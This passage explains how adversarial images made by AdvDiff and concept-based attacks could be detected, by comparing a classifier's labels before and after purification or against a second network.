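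A more useful detector would look for signs that a picture is fooling the classifier. Dai and colleagues recommend using their purified pictures mainly for this purpose, because purification lowers image quality. The defender classifies each picture before and after purification and flags it if the label changes. If every AdvDiff picture had fooled the ResNet-50 before purification, the label would have changed for at least the 42% that purification corrected. Unattacked generated pictures should mostly pass, since the network labelled 97.83% of them correctly after purification. False alarms would depend on how often purification changes the labels of ordinary photographs.

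A second classifier could serve the same purpose against concept-based images. The attack succeeded on ResNet-50 but rarely transferred to DenseNet-161, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least 95% of its images. They would also disagree on some ordinary photographs, which a person or a third classifier would need to check. An attacker with access to both networks could add the second one's gradient to the attack, so the defender would have to keep at least one of them secret.
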